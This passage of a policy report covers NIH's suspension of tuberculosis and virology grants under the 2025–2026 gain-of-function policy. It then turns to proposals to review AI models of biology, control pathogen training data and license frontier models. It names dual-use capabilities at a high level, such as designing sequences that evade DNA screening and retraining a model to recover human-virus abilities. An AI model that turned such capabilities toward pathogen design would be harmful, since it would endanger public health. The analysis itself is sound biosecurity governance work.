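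Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists do not usually regard it as a likely source of a dangerous outbreak. Some of the other suspended projects studied antibodies and did not use a pathogen directly. Treatment Action Group found that NIH had flagged 12 of the tuberculosis awards under the order's provision on resistance to treatment and evading detection. It argued that most of the studies used common techniques to study how the bacterium already resists drugs or survives treatment. The group has an interest in tuberculosis funding, but its count fits the one in *Science*.

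The critics' argument depends on the second part of the order's definition, which requires that the research could seriously harm society. An experiment on drug resistance may fit the definition's wording on resistance without meeting this requirement.

NIH defended how it drew up the list. According to its statement, reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH leadership asked NIAID for every project that might meet the definition. NIAID staff found these projects but "inappropriately" removed some they judged harmless. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, then ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause, with a final decision to follow under the new policy.

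Treatment Action Group cites a *Washington Post* report that Memoli had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH's reviewers considered safe. The two accounts largely agree on what happened but differ on whether the experts should have had a say before the funding stopped. In its statement, NIH did not argue that the tuberculosis studies were dangerous. The "temporary" pause had lasted a year when the new policy came out. Memoli had also flagged another 172 awards to the White House for possible suspension.

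Critics who wanted stricter rules also objected to the list. Ebright told Britschgi that it left out dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and avian influenza viruses that met the order's definition, and he accused the staff responsible for virology of deliberately failing to report them. The claim about motive is Ebright's own, but Britschgi also found almost no virology on the list. If both sets of critics are right, NIH stopped low-risk work and let riskier work continue under the same order.

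### Reactions to the 2026 policy

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has argued for tighter control since the H5N1 dispute and gave the 2025 order cautious support. He told Reardon that the ways of implementing the new policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". But Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, said she thought the policy was meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious disease.

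Both worry that vague wording will deter studies that carry almost no risk. Gronvall adds that researchers often cannot predict an experiment's result, which is why they run it. Epstein had already answered a similar objection to the earlier policies. He argued that any rule that applies before an experiment has to rely on expectations, because the alternative is to finish the research to learn whether anyone should have started it. This is a good defense of prediction in general, but it does not help an investigator who has to sign a statement about a particular project and could lose funding over a mistake.

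Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that he would rather see the government pay for safer facilities and training than prohibit research (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, defended the policy in *The Wall Street Journal* by saying that funding agencies would no longer assess their own work, according to 虎嗅网's translation. This answers part of the complaint about the mpox and Wuhan decisions. But the agencies keep the final decision, and the new review body relies mostly on others to send it the right projects.

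In 2025, Ebright had called for the policy to include a clear definition, monitoring, and loss of funding for institutions that broke the rules. He feared that it would cover only research in China and other "countries of concern". The final version applies to domestic research and has heavy penalties, so it meets at least part of his demand. Lipsitch's comment suggests that the definition is the weaker part.

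### How cases become known

Nobody is responsible for searching the scientific literature for experiments that should have gone to review, Inglesby told Zimmer and Mueller, so they come to public attention by chance. A tabloid headline brought attention to the Boston study, and a remark to a magazine did the same for the mpox proposal. The FDA and Texas studies drew no public rebuke and were discussed only because of the dispute over the Boston study. Such cases can show how review fails, for instance when a university pays for an experiment itself or an agency judges its own proposal, but not how often, because projects that reviewers handled well seldom make the news, and neither do dangerous ones that everybody missed.

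## Proposals to review AI research and models in a similar way

These disputes were all about laboratory work. The policies have done much less to address purely computational (in silico) research, which includes building AI models of biology.

### How the policies treat AI

The U.S. Government's 2024 policy covered in silico research only through voluntary guidance. It encouraged institutions to oversee any project, regardless of who funded it, that could produce a model directly enabling someone to design a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential or a new biological agent or toxin. Institutions that followed the guidance would weigh the project's benefits and risks, decide whether it should go ahead, and plan how to share results and datasets. Institutions did not have to report to the funding agency and faced no penalty for ignoring the guidance.

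At least one biomedical research institute, the Van Andel Institute in Michigan, took the advice. Its internal policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern* (2025), sets out how staff should identify purely computational work of this kind.

The 2026 policy contains no such encouragement. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even research that designs new forms of biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person "of concern". The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent in a laboratory. For example, a federally funded group may build a model that predicts which mutations would help a virus escape immunity. If the group then proposes to put those mutations into a live virus, the project may be DGOF.

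The policy also directs OSTP to convene a group of agencies to monitor advances where biology and AI meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes this group as an oversight body that will review how people use the technology. However, the policy assigns the group only monitoring, sets no deadline, and gives it no power to stop a project.

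Some evidence supports drawing the line between computer work and laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), describes a randomized study of 153 people in which access to language models did not significantly improve novices' success at laboratory tasks related to making viruses. In a separate study of tasks done on a computer, novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. No published study had yet shown an AI designing a new human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory. But researchers had used AI models to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of these viruses were viable.

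This line is weak because one group can build a model and another can use it. A federally funded laboratory could publish a model that someone without federal money then uses to make a pathogen, and no reviewer under the policy would see either step. Chan and colleagues cite an assessment of 57 leading biological AI tools in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. DNA purchases are one remaining checkpoint. In June 2026, according to Nextgov, technology executives including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked lawmakers to require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

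### Publication review

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) proposed that researchers explore risk assessment before publication in areas of special concern. It also suggested adopting practices from fields with more experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned that disclosure practices from computer security may not carry over to AI research. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, because the software's maker can fix it. This may not hold for AI research. If a paper shows how to generate more persuasive lies, for instance, there may be nothing to patch. The same warning applies to rules borrowed from biology, so anyone who applies them to AI has to show that the two fields are alike in the relevant way.

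Since then, publication review has mostly been up to individual organizations and journals. One of the more detailed schemes is RAND's *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), which the research organization wrote for its own biosecurity work, including work on AI in biology. RAND took its definition of worrying information almost word for word from the 2024 policy's definition of DURC and, like the policy, uses an independent review entity. It dropped the focus on listed agents because its staff handle hazards that are not on the federal lists.

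Under the RAND scheme, a project's leader assesses the risk before submitting a proposal, again within eight weeks of the start, and again at the end. Reviewers score the likelihood and impact of misuse on five-point scales. The result can be unrestricted publication, publication without sensitive methods or data, or, in rare cases, a halt to the project. Like the DURC policies, the scheme starts with researchers' judgment of their own work. RAND acknowledges that the scheme relies heavily on self-regulation and that self-regulation can fail.

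Interest has also moved to earlier stages of research. At a National Academies (2025) workshop on publishing in silico biology, participants suggested evaluating risks early, matching the level of oversight to the risk, and setting publication standards. The H5N1 dispute had already shown that reviewers can do little once the work is finished.

### Counting AI research as DURC

Grinbaum and Adomaitis went further in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023), proposing that powerful generative AI research should count as DURC. They rewrote biology's seven categories of worrying experiments to apply to language models.

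Some of the biology categories translate to AI better than others. One covers experiments that disrupt immunity or make a vaccine less effective. Grinbaum and Adomaitis compare this to language models outpacing defenses such as watermarks (hidden marks that identify machine-written text) and fact-checking tools. The comparison is reasonable, since both cases involve a specific defense and a way to defeat it. A reviewer could test whether a new method removes a watermark. However, they apply the category to the general progress of language models, which a committee cannot review.

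The translation of "host range" is much weaker. A pathogen's host range is the set of species it can infect, so an experiment that widens it puts new species at risk. The AI version covers the falling cost of copying and running a model, which widens the range of people who can misuse it. The "hosts" are therefore potential attackers instead of potential victims. Cheap access is also a feature of the whole technology, and almost any research that makes models more efficient contributes to it. A closer match might be research that adapts an attack on one AI system to work on others.

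DURC was meant to be a small category, but Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that research on generative AI and language models as a whole can be considered DURC. They kept the list of effects from the 2014 filter but dropped its other two parts, the list of agents and the committee's judgment on each project. Without these, reviewers can no longer use the label to identify which projects need attention.

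The two authors concede a more basic problem, which is that the framework would lack "teeth". The biology policies work mainly through public funding, but private companies pay for most leading AI development and do not depend on government support. Development is also spread across many countries.

They would still apply the DURC label to language models, mainly for symbolic and political reasons. They think the label would show that politicians recognize how much these models affect society, and would give scientists and governments a common set of rules for discussing the risks. It could also help to divide responsibility for harm among those who design, train, sell and use a model. Their practical recommendations include standard tests for deliberate abuse and attempts by independent testers to provoke harmful behavior, with the results published alongside the model. These are useful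 ideas, but a government could require them without using the label.

### The free-speech objection

A stricter proposal is to make AI research secret by classifying it. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examined how US courts might respond. They have legal doubts even though they support restrictions on dangerous AI and both work at organizations concerned with AI risk.

They conclude that enforcing secrecy on AI research would be a "classic prior restraint", a government order that forbids publication in advance. Courts presume that such orders violate the First Amendment. To justify one, the government must show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. It failed to show this in 1971, when it tried to stop *The New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

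The closest precedent for successfully blocking publication is from 1979, when a federal district court stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on it. Mark and Scher base their model for secret AI research on the Atomic Energy Act, the law used in that case, rather than on the rules for biology. They note that the government had direct evidence of what a nuclear bomb can do, while nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI.

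The free-speech and funding objections are closely connected. A biologist who accepts a federal grant also accepts its conditions, which can include limits on how to communicate the results. An AI company that takes no grant has agreed to no such conditions, so the government would have to forbid it to publish, which raises the most serious constitutional problem.

Mark and Scher think a licensing system for releasing models would have a better chance in court. They expect courts to protect the algorithms people write to train a model, but probably not its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Even if the First Amendment applies, courts allow licensing if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and requires the government to justify a refusal. These are predictions, because the Supreme Court has not ruled on whether software or the output of a language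 model is speech.

A test of whether a model gives instructions for biological weapons might still count as regulating speech by its content. The government would then need a compelling reason and a narrow rule. Mark and Scher think the government could meet this standard, because in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups without requiring proof of an imminent attack. They also think Congress would have to pass a new law. Copying the biology policies' wording into that law would be risky, because it includes unclear phrases such as "reasonably anticipated", which experts already interpret in different ways.

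### Reviewing biological AI models

Adapting the DURC policies is much easier to defend for AI models of biology, because these models pose the dangers that the policies describe. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) took the experimental outcomes in the 2024 policy and listed AI capabilities that could help someone achieve each of them. "Host range" keeps its biological meaning here, and the matching capability is designing genomes or proteins that turn an animal pathogen into a human one. For making a pathogen harder to detect, the capability is designing genetic sequences that work like a known dangerous one but look different enough to get past DNA screening.

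Pannu and colleagues made two main changes. They left out the list of agents because a model may help create something that is not on any list. They acknowledge that a list is easy to follow, but say it can give false reassurance. They also replaced a committee's forecast about an experiment with standardized tests of a finished model before its release. Developers would decide in advance which test results are unacceptable and how to respond to them. The most urgent tests would be for Category 2 capabilities, which could contribute to a pandemic.

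These tests are hard to design because the only way to find out for certain whether a model's virus design works is to make the virus, which creates the danger the test is supposed to prevent. The US government has therefore asked for "peaceful proxy" tests that use safer substitutes. When the paper came out, only one of the listed capabilities, generating viral variants that evade immunity, had been fully achieved and validated.

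*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026), which shares four authors with that earlier paper, proposes a review before a model is built. It argues that tests after training come too late for many biological models, because developers often publish the weights and nobody can recall them afterwards. It cites an analysis of more than 1,100 biological models in which fewer than 1.5% had any safeguards against misuse.

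The proposed process follows the 2024 policy closely. The lead researcher flags a planned model, an institutional board helps with the review, and funders check for cases that nobody flagged. A model needs review if its developers can reasonably expect it to have a capability of concern or if they will train it on sensitive pathogen data. Reviewers then score the risks and benefits and recommend safeguards, such as leaving some data out of the training set or giving access only to verified users. As a last resort, they can recommend not building the model.

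Hanke and colleagues make a good case that prediction may work here, because many biological models have a specific purpose known from the start, whereas general-purpose models often acquire abilities that nobody planned. Academics also build most biological models, so the funding objection is much weaker here than for companies such as OpenAI. A public or charitable funder could require a review now, without any new law.

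Hanke and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal also has the weaknesses of DURC review. Researchers may not flag their own models if doing so could cost them money or take up their time. Experts disagree about what they can "reasonably anticipate", and the uncertainty is greater for a model that hasn't been trained yet. Few people know enough about AI, biosecurity and national security to serve as reviewers. To make decisions more consistent, Hanke and colleagues suggest having at least two independent reviewers per case and keeping an anonymized registry of decisions. The registry would provide the kind of data that outsiders have lacked about DURC review.

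They want the process to be voluntary at first and, if it proves useful, to become mandatory for models that could pose pandemic-level risks. They had hoped the replacement for the 2024 policy might help introduce it. The 2026 policy, which came out seven weeks after their paper, places almost no requirements on purely computational work.

### Controlling the data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling the data that models learn from. Its five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) would determine who may use newly created data and how.

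| Level | What the data could teach a model | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | None, or optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or avoid detection | Verified identity |
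| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect people transmissible, virulent or resistant to immunity and treatment | Approval of the intended use |
| BDL-4 | What would make potential pandemic viruses worse than their known natural forms | Screening before access |

At the two highest levels, researchers would work in a secure computing environment. They would run their code on the data there, and only checked results could leave.

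There is fairly good evidence that leaving data out of a model's training reduces its capabilities, but anyone who has the data can restore some of what was lost. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect humans and related organisms from its training data, and the model performed poorly on tasks involving human viruses. According to Chan and colleagues, other researchers then trained it further on 110 human-infecting viruses, after which it became modestly able to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity.

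This result also exposes a gap in the proposal, because the virus sequences in that experiment already existed and the BDL rules would cover only new data. Bloomfield and colleagues expect laboratory measurements of what a virus's genes do to matter more than the sequences alone, and much of that data does not exist yet. They admit that some models already make useful predictions from sequences, and that they would have to revise the levels if this proved generally true.

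Their plan for enforcement rests on four principles, each a response to a problem with earlier research oversight:

- Rules should be clear and objective. The DURC policies left non-experts to apply vague standards.
- A neutral body should enforce them. NIH has often overseen research that it also pays for.
- Researchers should get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and be able to appeal. NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months, and their decisions are hard to challenge.
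- The rules should bind every scientist, including those at private companies. The DURC policies reach only institutions that take federal money.

Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Part of the old system would remain, with the lead researcher classifying the data before collecting any and an institutional or regional committee checking the decision. The Board would review the more worrying types of experiment, and an independent body would hear appeals. Bloomfield and colleagues consider self-regulation from start to finish inappropriate for this risk because the people in charge would be too close to the research.

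The principles fit the record in biology well. The mpox case, for example, supports the demand for a neutral body. But the proposal does not yet meet its own standard of clarity. Each level above BDL-0 covers data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model something, a phrase its authors criticize in the DURC policies. They leave the Board to replace it with exact lists of virus families, data types and quantities. They suggest that NIH write the first version if Congress is slow to act, but this would put a funder in charge again and leave out much of the private sector.

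### Government review of frontier models

The US government has also tested some frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Pannu and colleagues describe an October 2023 executive order that required federal agencies to develop standard tests for dangerous abilities in AI models. It also required developers to report any model trained mainly on biological sequences using more than 10^23 computing operations. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. That December, it published the results of a test of OpenAI's o1 model, which it had run with its British counterpart before the model came out. The next administration revoked the executive order in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement but left the institute in place.

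The testing of the two companies' models resembles DURC review but was not derived from it. In both systems, officials examine risky technology before it spreads. The DURC policies attach conditions to grants, while the two companies agreed to the tests voluntarily. Voluntary testing avoids the funding problem that Grinbaum and Adomaitis identified, though only while the companies cooperate. It also happens late, because the model already exists when testing starts.

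Some AI companies have kept the content of their biosecurity tests private because they worry that it could help an attacker, according to Pannu and colleagues. This secrecy makes the tests hard for outsiders to judge, as it did with HHS's pathogen reviews. The researchers suggest a secure system through which companies could share their tests with one another and with governments.

Other proposals would make review mandatory and start it earlier. Under the licensing system that Mark and Scher analyze, a developer would have to show that a powerful model was safe and get the government's permission before training it, publishing its weights or selling access to it. Their examples are federal agencies that certify aircraft designs, monitor drugs from early research until after they go on sale, and license nuclear reactors. A statute would bind companies whether or not they take public money,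 so it would cover developers that the DURC policies could not. However, Mark and Scher warn that federal rule-making may be too slow to keep up with AI.
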